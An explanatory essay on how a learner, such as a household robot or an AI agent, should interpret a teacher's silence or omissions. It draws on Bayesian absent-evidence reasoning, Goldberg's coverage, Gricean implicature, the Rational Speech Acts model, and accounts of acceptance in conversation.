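# What a teacher leaves unsaid, and how a learner should update on it

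## What can a teacher's silence mean, and how far should it move a learner?

People who learn from others rarely get feedback on everything they do. A music teacher corrects a pupil's rhythm but doesn't mention the fingering. A manager thanks an employee for a report but doesn't mention the appendix. The pupil and the employee then have to decide what the silence means, if anything. Philosophers have treated this as a question about absent evidence, while linguists and psychologists have studied how listeners interpret what a speaker leaves out. It also matters in computer science, because engineers now train and correct many machines through human feedback, which is never complete.

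For example, an owner asks a tidying robot to clear a desk. The robot stacks the books, wipes the surface and throws some loose papers into the recycling. The owner comes in and says the desk looks great, but does not mention the papers. There will be more loose papers on the desk tomorrow, and the robot must decide what to do with them.

The owner here is the teacher, a word that covers anyone whose feedback, instructions or examples a learner uses to find out what that person wants: a trainer, a supervisor, a rater, an ordinary user. The learner is whoever does the updating, whether a person, a robot or an AI system. A feature is a property of an outcome that the teacher may or may not care about. The cleanness of the desk is a feature, and so is the fate of the papers. Learning what the teacher wants then amounts to estimating a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much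 the teacher wants them. For the desk it might be as simple as

score = (desk is clean) + w × (papers are in the recycling)

where w is positive if the owner likes having the papers gone, zero if the owner does not care, and negative if the owner wanted to keep them. The praise is good evidence that a clean desk counts. It leaves w open.

Strictly speaking, the owner's remark is an omission, a response that leaves some feature out, while silence is no response at all to something the learner did. For the papers, the same arithmetic applies to both. But a remark about the desk shows that the owner was in the room and looking at something, and listeners may read more into a remark that skips the papers than into no remark. Linguists call what a speaker conveys in this way an implicature.

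The robot can read the missing comment as approval, irrelevance or inattention. If the owner saw that the papers were gone and was glad, throwing out papers becomes part of the job, and the robot might reasonably start on the ones on the floor as well. If papers don't matter to the owner, the robot should do whatever is least trouble. If the owner never noticed, the robot has learned nothing about papers, and if there was a fair chance that somebody needed them, it would do better to leave tomorrow's in a pile.

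A glad owner and an indifferent owner are equally unlikely to complain, so the absence of a complaint raises the probability of both in the same proportion and hardly helps to tell them apart. It can count against a negative w, so the hypothesis worth testing is that the owner didn't want the papers thrown out, against the alternative that the owner was either glad or indifferent.

### The weight of a single silence

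Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, fixes how far the robot should move. In its odds form the rule is

odds after the silence = odds before × P(silence if unwanted) / P(silence if acceptable)

and the fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, set out the problem in this form. A ratio below 1 should reassure the learner, a ratio of exactly 1 should leave its belief where it was, and a ratio above 1 makes silence bad news.

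It is easy to forget that silence can be a sign that something is wrong. If an owner says thank you 90% of the time when pleased but, out of politeness, complains only half the time when displeased, the probability of silence is 0.1 when all is well and 0.5 when something is wrong. Silence is then five times as likely when something is wrong, so a robot that put the chance of having done wrong at 20% should raise it to about 56%. Young and colleagues found that people reason along similar lines. They gave 325 British participants short dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about whether a tax policy had worked. Participants took the silence as evidence against whatever the politician would have liked to claim, but gave it less weight when the politician was a junior member with no role in finance, who might not have known the answer. A probability model using the background beliefs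 of a separate group accounted for 98% of the variation in the average answers. However, the model had only eight averages to fit, and the source in every scenario had an obvious motive, which a tired owner looking at a desk may not have.

Silence can be evidence, despite the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argued that textbook examples of this fallacy are usually weak arguments rather than unsound ones. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, gives a short proof that the motto fails in ordinary cases. Suppose an owner is more likely to object if they mind something than if they don't. The probabilities of objecting and not objecting add up to one in each case, so silence is more likely if the owner doesn't mind. Hearing no objection therefore lowers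 the probability that the owner minds.

Stephens's proof requires that the reasoner is not already certain and takes account of everything else known about the situation, and that somebody has looked. A cabin owner who finds no bear tracks in the snow has evidence that no bear came by, unless a friend staying at the cabin likes to cover up tracks or the owner never went outside. In both exceptions, the chance of seeing tracks is the same with or without a bear, so the ratio is 1. Likewise, a robot learns nothing from the silence of an owner who never goes near the recycling bin. Stephens also notes that the proof shows which way to update but not how much. Silence from an owner who might have objected should reassure the robot somewhat, but the change could be as small as a hundredth of a percentage point.

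Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, prove a related theorem, that failing to find a good argument for a claim lowers its probability, provided that the claim is more probable when there are more good arguments for it and that arguments are easier to find when there are more of them. The main difficulty, which they raise, is that the same reasoning often applies equally well to the opposite claim. Someone who notices the lack of arguments for a claim but ignores the lack of arguments against it has what they call "selective epistemic vision". The robot can easily make this mistake, because it heard no complaint about the papers but no thanks for removing them either. Using the likelihood ratio avoids the mistake only if the learner honestly estimates the denominator, which is how often a contented owner would have kept quiet.

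### Coverage: noticing and speaking up

The numerator depends on coverage, the probability that the teacher would have noticed a problem and spoken up about it. If the owner notices what went into the recycling with probability n, and objects with probability s after noticing something unwanted, then coverage is n × s and the probability of silence about an unwanted act is 1 − ns. Keeping the two factors separate is useful because they can be low for different reasons. Owners fail to notice because they are busy or the bin has a lid, and they notice but say nothing because they are polite, in a hurry, or think the matter too small to raise.

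Historians encountered this product long before roboticists did. *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (Milstead, 2018) takes up a method that the philosopher Timothy McGrew proposed for judging what an old author's silence proves. The method multiplies three probabilities: that the author would have noticed the event, that the author would then have recorded it, and that the record would have survived. If the odds that the event happened start out even and each of these probabilities is 0.9, silence raises the probability that it did not happen from 0.5 to 0.79. If each is 0.67, silence raises it only to 0.59. Silence is weaker evidence still when the chain has more links. The Victorian critic Walter Cassels inferred that the early bishop Papias did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the later historian Eusebius does not report Papias mentioning them. That argument needs six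 links, and with each at 0.6, silence raises the probability only from 0.5 to 0.51. A robot that hears from its owner only through a housekeeper's weekly note relies on a similar chain.

*Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) applied the idea to omissions, as in the praise for the desk. It allowed a source three possible outputs, yes, no and nothing, and let the probability of "nothing" vary with how complete the source's information is. A railway timetable is nearly complete, so if a station is missing from it, the train does not stop there. In the paper's experiment, 95 students judged James, a school-leaver applying to study mathematics. A reference that called him only punctual and smartly dressed lowered their ratings when it came from his maths teacher, but the same words had no reliable effect when they came from a personal tutor who met him once a term. The teacher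 would have known about his mathematics and had every reason to mention it, whereas the tutor might not have known. The theory correlated only moderately with individual participants' ratings (0.43), so it describes the general tendency better than it predicts any one reader's judgment.

The term "coverage" comes from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, who used it to explain when a person can reasonably think "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now". *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) lists his five conditions: the person relies on a source; the source reliably discovers and reports matters of the relevant kind; it has had enough time to do so; it has been silent; and the person would be able to receive a report if one came. In an interview with Iran Daily (2023), Goldberg gave examples where the conditions fail. Nobody can expect the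 *New York Times* to have covered something that happened in Chicago fifteen minutes ago, and a person in a remote house with no internet or newspapers learns nothing from not having heard.

The condition about time matters for the robot because the owner might not miss the papers until the following week, when looking for a receipt. Silence that evening is weaker evidence than continued silence a month later, since by then the owner has had many more chances to notice.

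Coverage also varies from one feature to the next. *Social Epistemic Warrant?* (Levy, 2026) argues that laypeople who trust scientists can use Goldberg's principle, but only for matters big enough that the news would reach them. The public would hear if climate scientists abandoned the broad outline of their views. Most people would not hear if the scientists changed an estimated range of warming from 2.5–4 degrees to 2.45–3.98, so they cannot infer anything from not having heard. Similarly, an owner would surely mention a missing passport but might never mention a missing flyer. Praise for the desk, or even a complaint about it, shows little about whether anyone was watching the bin.

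A learner can also be wrong about its own coverage without any sign of the error. Goldberg's *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage* gives the example of a friend who flatly denied that extreme world poverty had fallen over two decades, because he would have heard about it. It had fallen, but the news had given it little attention. Levy points out that coverage depends on whether the sources really are reliable, and that having it may feel the same from the inside as only thinking one has it. Likewise, a robot gets exactly the same feedback from an attentive, contented owner as from one who never looks in the bin.

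Goldberg's account and the Bayesian one are compatible but address different questions. Goldberg asks when silence is good enough for knowledge, which requires nearly complete coverage. Pedersen and Kallestrup argue that when coverage is that complete, lacking evidence good enough to justify a belief amounts to having evidence good enough to justify its denial. Few teachers come close to that standard, but the Bayesian calculation is still useful for a teacher with 40% coverage, as long as the learner does not treat the result as knowledge.

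### One silence, and then five

Suppose the robot begins with a probability of 0.2 that throwing out the papers is unwanted. It thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the owner is attentive, in the sense of checking what goes into the recycling, and that an attentive owner objects to an unwanted act with probability 0.8. For simplicity, let an owner who finds the act acceptable never comment on it. The bottom of the likelihood ratio is then 1, and the top is

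1 − ns = 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6

The robot starts at a probability of 20%, which is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. One silence multiplies those odds by 0.6, giving 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of 0.15/1.15, or about 13%.

Now let the robot throw out papers on five evenings and hear nothing each time. What this is worth depends on why owners are inattentive. Suppose attentiveness is fixed for the whole period, so that this owner either checks the bin every evening or never does. An owner who never checks, which has probability 1 − n, is certain to be silent on all k evenings. An owner who always checks, which has probability n, lets each unwanted act pass with probability 1 − s, and lets k of them pass with probability (1 − s)^k. Adding the two cases gives

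P(k silences if unwanted) = (1 − n) + n(1 − s)^k

Suppose instead that attention is a fresh matter every evening, as if the owner tossed a coin each time to decide whether to look. Each evening then has its own probability of silence, 1 − ns, and the evenings multiply:

P(k silences if unwanted) = (1 − ns)^k

For a single evening the formulas agree. After that they separate quickly.

| Silences in a row | Ratio, attentiveness fixed | Probability unwanted | Ratio, attention fresh each time | Probability unwanted |
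|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 13.0% | 0.600 | 13.0% |
| 2 | 0.520 | 11.5% | 0.360 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 0.504 | 11.2% | 0.216 | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.500 | 11.1% | 0.078 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 0.500 | 11.1% | 0.006 | 0.2% |

If attentiveness is fixed and the robot wrongly treats the evenings as independent, after five evenings it will estimate the risk at about 2% when it should estimate 11%. After ten, it will be nearly certain that it has permission.

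The flattening in the fixed case occurs because (1 − s)^k shrinks towards zero as k grows, so the ratio settles at 1 − n, the probability that the owner was never looking. Suppose the act is unwanted. After one silence, it is already five times as likely that the owner is not checking as that the owner checked and let it pass, and after five silences it is more than three thousand times as likely. An owner who is not checking is certain to be silent tomorrow, and so is an owner who finds the act acceptable. Tomorrow's silence is therefore almost equally probable whether the act is unwanted or acceptable, so it barely changes the robot's estimate. With these numbers, the robot's probability that the act is unwanted cannot fall below one in nine, however many times this owner is silent. A single silence from an owner whom the robot thinks 90% likely to be attentive would lower it to 6.5%.

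The multiplying formula would be correct for five housemates who each came by once, if their habits of checking were independent. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, draws the same contrast for scientific evidence, between two reports that share one source of possible error and two reports whose possible errors are separate. An earlier model by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann treated an unreliable source as a randomiser. On that assumption, repeated agreement from a single source can be surprisingly valuable, because a randomiser would probably have contradicted itself. Claveau objects that unreliable sources are seldom random. For example, someone who runs the same misleading correlation twice on the same data gets the same number twice.

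An inattentive owner is an unreliable source in Claveau's sense, as the formulas show. Let r be the probability that a source is reliable, and a the probability that an unreliable source gives a favourable report regardless of the truth. Two favourable reports have a likelihood ratio of a²(1 − r) / (r + a²(1 − r)) if they share a source, and [a(1 − r) / (r + a(1 − r))]² if they do not. An inattentive owner is always silent, which counts as a favourable report, so a is 1 and the ratios become 1 − r and (1 − r)². These are the robot's two formulas for two evenings when the owner always objects after noticing.

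Repeated signals can even lower confidence in a conclusion. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes an imaginary laboratory test for whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. The test is positive 70% of the time for British clay and 30% for Italian, but one pot in a hundred comes from a workshop whose methods produce a positive 90% of the time whatever the clay. Confidence in a British origin peaks at five positives in a row. After that, further positives increasingly suggest that the pot came from the unusual workshop, and confidence falls back towards 50%. In the paper's police line-up example, if there is a 1% chance that the whole procedure is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise certainty of guilt to 95%.

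The robot's belief levelled off rather than reversing because of the simplifying assumption that a contented owner never comments. If an attentive owner who is happy about the papers instead mentions them with probability 0.3 each evening, a long silence suggests inattention even when all is well, since an attentive owner would have said something nice by now. The probability that the act is unwanted falls from 20% to 15% after one silence and to just under 15% after two, then rises to 17.6% after five and 19.6% after ten. The robot's estimate ends up roughly where it began, and the robot has learned mainly that the owner isn't paying attention. This version is perhaps more realistic, since attentive people tend to comment now and then.

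A recent paper on AI systems, *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026), gets this partly right. It studies the file of standing instructions that an AI agent, a language model carrying out tasks for a user, loads at the start of each session. A reviewer reads transcripts and may notice that an instruction is missing. The paper's statistical model gives each missing instruction its own detection rate, which is the right way to stop an uneventful transcript from passing as proof that nothing was missing. But it also assumes that whether the reviewer notices a gap in one session is independent of whether they notice it in another. That suits a reviewer whose attention wanders at random, though if the reviewer never thinks to look for a certain kind of gap, it would produce the false confidence shown in the right-hand column of the table.

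*Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small language model that learns from its users' reactions. None of the model's three versions learns anything from silence, a cautious choice that in effect fixes the likelihood ratio at 1. With that ratio, the tidying robot would stay at 20% when it could have moved to 13%, a modest loss compared with the error of believing 2% when the right figure is 11%.

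All of this depends on n and s, which the learner has to estimate. Milstead quotes John Lange's objection, made about history, that there may be no way to determine such probabilities for a one-off event in the distant past. A robot that works for the same owner every day has an easier task because it can keep count. If it knows that it left a coffee ring on the desk or put a book back upside down, it can record whether the owner remarked on it. Evidence about the bin in particular is the most useful. Suppose that after the five silent evenings the owner complains about a glass jar in the recycling, and the robot learns that the owner has gone through the bin every night. Then n was 1, the ratio for the five silences is 0.2^5, and the probability that the papers were unwanted drops below one in ten thousand. If the owner happened to look only on the night of the jar, the complaint gives the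 robot no reason to raise n for the earlier nights.

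## What do listeners infer from what a speaker leaves out?

The tidying robot could only find out how often its owner speaks up by keeping count. Listeners in a conversation often don't need this count, because people talk for a purpose and both sides know roughly how much that purpose requires them to say. The philosopher Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, proposed that people expect one another to follow a cooperative principle by contributing whatever their shared purpose requires at that point.

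Grice divided the principle into more specific maxims. Under the maxim of quantity, speakers give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires. Grice also considered a rule against giving more than that, but had doubts about it. The maxim of relation is to be relevant, and further maxims cover truthfulness and clarity. Grice thought similar expectations hold outside conversation. Someone who needs four screws to mend a car expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

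### Working out an omission

Suppose a mechanic looks over a customer's bicycle, hands it to an apprentice and tells him to fix the front brake. She doesn't mention the rear brake. Following Grice's general pattern, the apprentice can reason like this:

1. She said that the front brake needs fixing and left out the rear one.
2. They both want the bicycle to be safe, so a faulty rear brake would be relevant, and mentioning it would have taken only a few more words.
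3. She has given no sign that she is unwilling to help or to say more.
4. If she believed that the rear brake was faulty, she would have said so. She therefore doesn't believe it.
5. She has just examined both brakes, so she must have an opinion about the rear one.
6. She therefore believes that the rear brake is fine.
7. She knows that he can work this out and has done nothing to stop him, so she has conveyed it.

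At step 4 the apprentice has only a weak conclusion, that the mechanic was not in a position to say more, which would also be true if she had never looked at the rear brake. He reaches the strong conclusion, that she believes the rear brake is fine, only at step 6. He needs step 5 to get there because someone who doesn't believe that a brake is faulty may have no view about it. Even the strong conclusion concerns only her opinion, so the apprentice must also trust her judgement before he lets the customer ride away.

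Geurts's *Quantity Implicatures* quotes John Stuart Mill making the same point in 1865. If Mill tells a parent that he saw some of their children today, the parent may infer that he did not see them all, but only if Mill must have known whether the children he saw were all of them.

Two of Grice's examples show the difference. In one, a traveller who wants to visit a friend in France asks where the friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France". The speaker knows that this is too vague to be useful, and the best explanation is that a more exact answer would have been a guess, so the traveller concludes only that the speaker doesn't know the town. In the other, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job, and mentions only his excellent English and regular attendance. Ignorance can't explain the omission, because the teacher taught him, and a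 teacher who didn't want to help need not have written at all. The reader concludes that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy. Harris and colleagues tested much the same contrast in their experiment with the maths teacher and the personal tutor.

Step 7 distinguishes what a speaker communicates from what a listener merely works out. Grice required that both people have the relevant background knowledge and that both know or assume this. Linguists call this shared background common ground. If the apprentice had secretly watched the mechanic test the rear brake, he could infer what she thought of it, but she wouldn't have conveyed anything, because she didn't know he could work it out. She can also cancel the inference by adding that she hasn't got to the rear brake yet.

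A bicycle has many other parts that she didn't mention. Geurts discusses a similar case in which someone asks who is coming to a meeting and hears three names. The listener may infer that nobody else is coming, even though no single word in the answer has a stronger alternative. Geurts therefore suggests that listeners consider whether the speaker might believe more people are coming, and reason that the speaker would then have said so. The apprentice can reason this way about each part separately. He can draw a strong conclusion about the rear brake, but only a weak one about the dynamo if the mechanic never switched on the lights.

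### Not so, or as usual?

Listeners can also draw opposite conclusions from the same kind of omission, such as when a speaker doesn't say whose something is. Grice noticed that if someone says a man went into "a house", listeners assume the house wasn't his own, but if someone says "I broke a finger", they assume the finger was the speaker's own.

The linguist Stephen Levinson offered rules of thumb for such cases in his book *Presumptive Meanings*. Bultinck (2001) explains two of them in *Review of Levinson, Presumptive Meanings*. One is that what isn't said isn't so. Another is that when a speaker describes something simply, the listener can assume it is the usual kind. Levinson illustrated both with the sentence "There's a blue pyramid on the red cube". Listeners conclude that there is no cone on the cube, because the speaker would have mentioned one. They also conclude that the pyramid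 touches the cube, though the speaker didn't say so, because things that are "on" other things usually touch them.

The rules conflict when a visitor to a household where everyone takes milk asks for tea without mentioning milk. The rule that what isn't said isn't so implies that the visitor wants it black, while the rule that simple descriptions mean the usual thing implies that the visitor wants milk.

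Levinson's rule about what isn't said depends on a contrast that both people have in mind. If a café's menu lists "tea" and "tea with milk" separately, a customer who asks for tea implies that they don't want milk. In a kitchen where everyone has only ever asked for milky tea, there is no such contrast, so anyone who wants it black has to say so. When this rule and the rule about assuming what is usual both apply, Levinson has the listener draw the conclusion from the contrast first, then add assumptions about what is usual only if they fit with that conclusion and the rest of the context. The café order therefore means tea without milk, even if most people usually take milk.

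Grice explains the house example by what listeners expect to be told. People's dealings with their own things tend to have different consequences from their dealings with other people's. A hole in my roof, for instance, is more urgent for me than a hole in yours. A listener is therefore likely to want to know whether the house is the person's own, and the speaker should say. A speaker who doesn't is probably not in a position to.

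A learner therefore needs to know what else the speaker could have said and what is usual, and a newcomer may not know either. An owner who asks a robot to put the books away won't add that they should stand upright with their spines outwards. If the owner normally says "books and papers", "books" alone is a reason to leave the papers where they are. Otherwise, the robot should do whatever the household usually does with the papers. A robot that arrived yesterday can't tell which case applies, although the instruction sounds complete to the owner.

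Levinson treated these readings as preferred interpretations that change little across contexts. Geurts rejects the idea that quantity implicatures hold by default. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics*, experiments suggest that some interpretations may be automatic, but that reasoning plays a larger role than researchers first assumed. The disagreement matters most when the apprentice doesn't know whether the mechanic looked at the rear brake. If he reads omissions by default, he will assume the brake is fine until he learns that she didn't look. If he reasons as Mill did, he will want to know that she looked before assuming anything.

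### When the speaker says nothing at all

Nearly all of Grice's examples begin with something a person said. In one, a guest at a tea party calls someone an old bag and "a moment of appalled silence" follows, but Grice analyses only the remark about the weather that comes after it. Swanson (2016), in *Omissive Implicature*, argues that the silence can carry an implicature too. By not saying something that others expect them to say, a person can convey that they didn't have sufficient reason, all things considered, to say it.

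Swanson first applies this idea to a difficulty in Grice's account that linguists call the symmetry problem. Suppose a sign says that prayer is permitted here. A reader may reason that the writer would have said "required" if prayer were required, and conclude that it isn't. But the writer would also have said "optional" if prayer were optional, so by the same reasoning it isn't optional and, since it is permitted, must be required. The two arguments have the same form but contradictory conclusions. A preference for short messages doesn't choose between them, because "required" and "optional" are about equally short.

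Swanson treats both omissions as facts that need explaining and uses the context to choose the better explanation. It is usually more useful to convey that prayer isn't required than that it is either compulsory or forbidden, and an author who wanted to convey that it was required would normally just say so. In other contexts the opposite reading is better. A nurse who tells a patient "You can come in now" means that the patient has to come in. The nurse left out "you have to" because it might sound pushy, and left out "but you don't have to" because it would be false. Teachers talk like this too, and a supervisor who says "you could check the totals again" probably wants them checked.

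Swanson's account also limits what silence can convey. If someone has pressured a person to keep quiet, the pressure is enough to explain the silence, and listeners are not entitled to infer agreement. Even without pressure, the reasons for a silence can be unclear. The Nazi leaders never apologised for their supporters' violence, which conveyed that they saw insufficient reason to apologise, but not whether they thought the violence was justified or apologies were weak. Grice would say that an implicature with several possible explanations conveys only that one or another of them is true. Swanson replies that by not bothering to explain themselves, the leaders also conveyed that they were above having to.

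One objection to this extension of Grice, which Swanson acknowledges, is that Grice seems to require the listener to start from the meaning of the words used, and silence has no words. A more serious objection is that the speaker may not have intended to communicate anything. Swanson counts it as an implicature when philosophers who wrote about human rights never wrote about slavery or colonial conquest, even if they weren't trying to communicate anything by the omission. The philosopher Charles Mills, whom Swanson quotes on this example, calls the silence good evidence of what interested them. Such evidence seems enough for a learner who only wants to estimate what a teacher cares about, whether or not the teacher meant to communicate it. The difference between what a teacher conveys and what a learner guesses matters more when something goes wrong. The mechanic shares the blame for a failed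 rear brake if she conveyed that it was fine, but she may not if the apprentice merely guessed that it was.

The implicature also carries little information. Almost anyone who stays silent, whether from contentment, fear or boredom, lacks sufficient reason to speak, all things considered, so any interesting conclusion depends on what the listener adds. Swanson doubts that any general, exceptionless principles govern those additions. That may be right, but without such principles the theory is better at explaining a reading that listeners have already settled on than at predicting a new one.

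### The Rational Speech Acts model

A more predictive approach turns Grice's reasoning into arithmetic. The Rational Speech Acts model starts with an imaginary literal listener, who takes every message at face value. A speaker then chooses messages according to how much they would tell that literal listener about the true situation. Finally, the real listener hears a message and uses Bayes' theorem to work back to the situation that probably led the speaker to choose it. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, extended the model to speakers who may know only part of the situation. When the speaker is fully informed and all messages are equally easy to say, the rule for choosing is

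P(message | situation) ∝ P(situation | message, taken literally)^α

where α measures how reliably the speaker picks the most informative message.

A is the front brake and B is the rear brake. Either only A is faulty or both are, and the apprentice thinks these are equally likely. The mechanic can say "fix A" or "fix A and B", neither message takes any effort, and α is 1. "Fix A" is literally true in both situations, so a literal listener who hears it gives each a probability of 1/2. "Fix A and B" is true only if both are faulty, so a literal listener who hears it is certain that both are.

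If only A is faulty, "fix A" is the mechanic's only true message. If both are faulty, "fix A" has a weight of 1/2 and "fix A and B" has a weight of 1, so she chooses "fix A" a third of the time.

| What is faulty | Chance of "fix A" | Chance of "fix A and B" |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1/3 | 2/3 |

When the apprentice hears "fix A", his probability that B is fine becomes

(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 3/4

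The omission has raised it from 1/2 to 3/4.

Now suppose there was only an even chance that the mechanic had checked B. If she didn't check, she says "fix A", because "fix A and B" might be false and the model gives a message that might be false an infinitely low expected value. The probability of hearing "fix A" when both are faulty is then 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1 = 2/3, and the probability that B is fine rises only to

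(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2/3) = 3/5

This is the coverage calculation again. If the mechanic checked B with probability n, the likelihood ratio is 1 − n × 2/3, which is the robot's formula, 1 − ns, with s = 2/3. The robot had to estimate s from its owner's habits, whereas here s follows from assuming that the mechanic is trying to be informative.

An omission is stronger evidence when the speaker is more careful, but doubt about whether she checked limits how strong it can be. With α at 3.4, the value that best fitted Goodman and Stuhlmüller's data, the apprentice's probability rises from 3/4 to about 92% if he is sure that the mechanic checked. If there was only an even chance that she did, it rises from 3/5 to 65%, and no value of α can take it above 2/3. An omission is weaker evidence when saying more takes effort. If the trouble of adding "and B" halves the weight of the longer message,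 the apprentice's probability is 2/3 rather than 3/4 when he is sure that the mechanic checked.

The result also depends on which other messages the mechanic could have used, which is the symmetry problem. If a third message, "fix A, B is fine", is just as easy to say, a mechanic who finds only A faulty says "fix A" a third of the time, as often as one who finds both faulty. The apprentice's belief that B is fine then stays at 1/2, and he learns nothing from the omission. If the mechanic's reluctance to list things that work cuts the third message's weight to a quarter, his belief rises to 2/3. He can take "fix A" as evidence that B is fine only because mechanics report faults more readily than they report the absence of faults.

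### Do people allow for what the speaker knows?

Goodman and Stuhlmüller tested the model's main prediction, that listeners infer less from an omission when the speaker knows less. They recruited 50 people online for each of two experiments. In a typical scenario, Laura's company receives three letters, and such letters almost always contain cheques. Laura says on the phone how many she has looked at, and that some of the letters have cheques. Participants divided $100 among the possible numbers of letters with cheques, before and after hearing from her. They also bet on whether she knew the exact number.

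When Laura had looked at all three letters, participants bet much less on three cheques than on two, which is the usual inference from "some" to "not all". When she had looked at only one or two, their bets on two did not reliably exceed their bets on three. With only about 30 usable answers in each of those conditions, the experiment could have missed a small effect. The direct comparison between conditions is more convincing, because bets on three cheques were clearly lower when Laura had looked at all the letters than when she had looked at only some.

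In the second experiment Laura gave a number instead of saying "some". When she said that one letter had a cheque, participants took her to mean exactly one if she had looked at all three letters, but not if she had looked at only one. If she had looked at two, they bet more on one cheque than on three but not more than on two, since the letter she hadn't opened might hold another. The model had predicted this partial inference. Across both experiments, its predictions correlated at 0.96 with the average bets after the researchers fitted two parameters.

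That analysis left out participants who didn't believe what Laura implied about her own knowledge, which removed 45 of the 150 answers in the first experiment. When Laura said she had looked at two letters out of three, participants still bet an average of $35 that she knew the exact number. When Goodman and Stuhlmüller put these answers back and gave the model each participant's own estimate of what Laura knew, the correlation was 0.95. So the participants who doubted Laura reasoned much as the model predicts, but from a different assumption about what she knew.

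The results count against theories in which grammar alone turns "some" into "not all", regardless of what the speaker knows. Goodman and Stuhlmüller accept that such theories could make an exception for speakers who lack full knowledge, though the theories would need further additions to explain the partial inference. The experiments measured only final judgements, so they can't show whether people first assume "not all" and then withdraw it. Goodman and Stuhlmüller also took the second experiment to support the view that "one" literally means "at least one". Bultinck had argued against that view of number words in the review of Levinson, on the grounds that in recorded usage a plain "three" always means exactly three.

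Later researchers have extended the model. Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2016) made the listener uncertain about what the words mean, to explain, among other things, why an unusual phrase suggests an unusual situation. *Modeling pragmatic inference*, an online text, describes a listener who doesn't know how much the speaker saw and may revise that estimate after hearing the message. Laura announced how many letters she had opened, but teachers seldom say how much they have seen. In the brake example, the apprentice began with an even chance that the mechanic had checked B. A mechanic who has checked says "fix A" two thirds of the time on average, and one who hasn't always says it. On hearing "fix A", the apprentice should therefore lower the probability that she checked from 1/2 to 2/5, while raising the probability that the brake is fine.

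## When does failing to object count as accepting?

Unlike in the mechanic example, the learner often speaks or acts first, and the teacher carries on without objecting. Suppose the tidying robot reports, "I've recycled the papers you don't need," and the owner replies, "Great, could you do the kitchen now?" The owner hasn't objected, but whether that counts as accepting depends partly on what "accepting" means. Some philosophers use it to mean treating a claim as true for the time being. Psychologists who study conversation use it to mean showing that one has understood, and to a judge it can mean taking on an obligation.

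### Accepted unless somebody objects

In 1978 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker argued that an assertion adds its content to the common ground unless somebody rejects it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* gives the example of Betty and Barney, who agree that the day will be dry but haven't settled whether it will be warm enough to swim. Their common ground leaves open both warm and cold dry days. Betty then reads the forecast and tells Barney that it will be warm enough. On Stalnaker's rule, her assertion eliminates the cold days unless Barney disputes the forecast, so he can accept it by saying nothing.

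*Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (Lewis, 1979) describes a similar rule for presuppositions, which are things a sentence takes for granted without stating. The robot's report, for example, presupposes that the owner doesn't need the papers. If a sentence requires a presupposition that the parties haven't yet made, they generally start making it at once unless someone objects. Lewis called this accommodation, and pointed out that baseball has nothing like it. If a batter walks to first base after only three balls, he has broken the rules and the count stays at three.

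A presupposition can survive when the listener objects to the rest of the sentence. In an example from *Common Ground* (Stalnaker 2002), Alice says that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob may answer that the sister can take a bus, which rejects Alice's excuse but accepts that she has a sister. He has good reason to accept this, since Alice would know. A robot has no such authority about which papers its owner needs, so an owner who lets the remark pass has much less reason to believe it. Stalnaker adds that a speaker shouldn't present as background something that the listener may want to discuss, as a daughter does when she tells her father that she forgot to mention that she and her fiancé are moving to Seattle. The robot's passing mention of the papers has the same fault if the papers matter.

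Accepting in this sense also doesn't require belief. Stalnaker defines the common ground as whatever everyone accepts for the purpose of the conversation, believes that everyone accepts, believes that everyone believes that everyone accepts, and so on. At a party, Alice refers to "the man drinking a martini". Bob knows that the glass contains Perrier, but he doesn't correct her because that would distract from what she wants to tell him about the man. It is then common ground that the man is drinking a martini, although Bob doesn't believe it. An owner who wants to talk about the kitchen may likewise leave "the papers you don't need" uncorrected, and the robot would learn very little about whether the owner needed them.

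Now suppose the robot says nothing and puts the papers in the recycling while the owner watches. Lewis remarks that when something conspicuous happens during a conversation, the parties immediately presuppose that it happened. It therefore becomes common ground that the papers are in the bin, but not that the robot was allowed to put them there. Lewis treats permission separately, using the example of a master and a slave. The limits on what the slave may do change when the master says that something is permissible or impermissible. Under this rule, the slave can't change them by overstepping them and waiting for a reaction, and the robot gains no permission from an owner who just moves on.

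Silence might still help settle what an earlier instruction permitted. Ball (2018), in *Lewisian Scorekeeping and the Future*, argues that on Lewis's theory, what people say depends partly on how the conversation goes afterwards. Whether "clear the desk" covered the papers could then depend on whether the owner objects on finding them gone. But the permission would still come from the instruction, so this argument doesn't extend to acts that the instruction couldn't reasonably have covered.

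### Signs of having understood

A listener may fail to object because they were distracted, or because they misheard "She's leaving" as "She's sleeping". In *Contributing to Discourse*, Clark and Schaefer (1989) used such cases to argue that an assertion doesn't become common ground just because nobody rejects it. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) also argued that people who looked only for signs of trouble would often accept things with little justification. The listener may not even have noticed that anyone spoke, in which case their silence isn't evidence that they accepted what was said.

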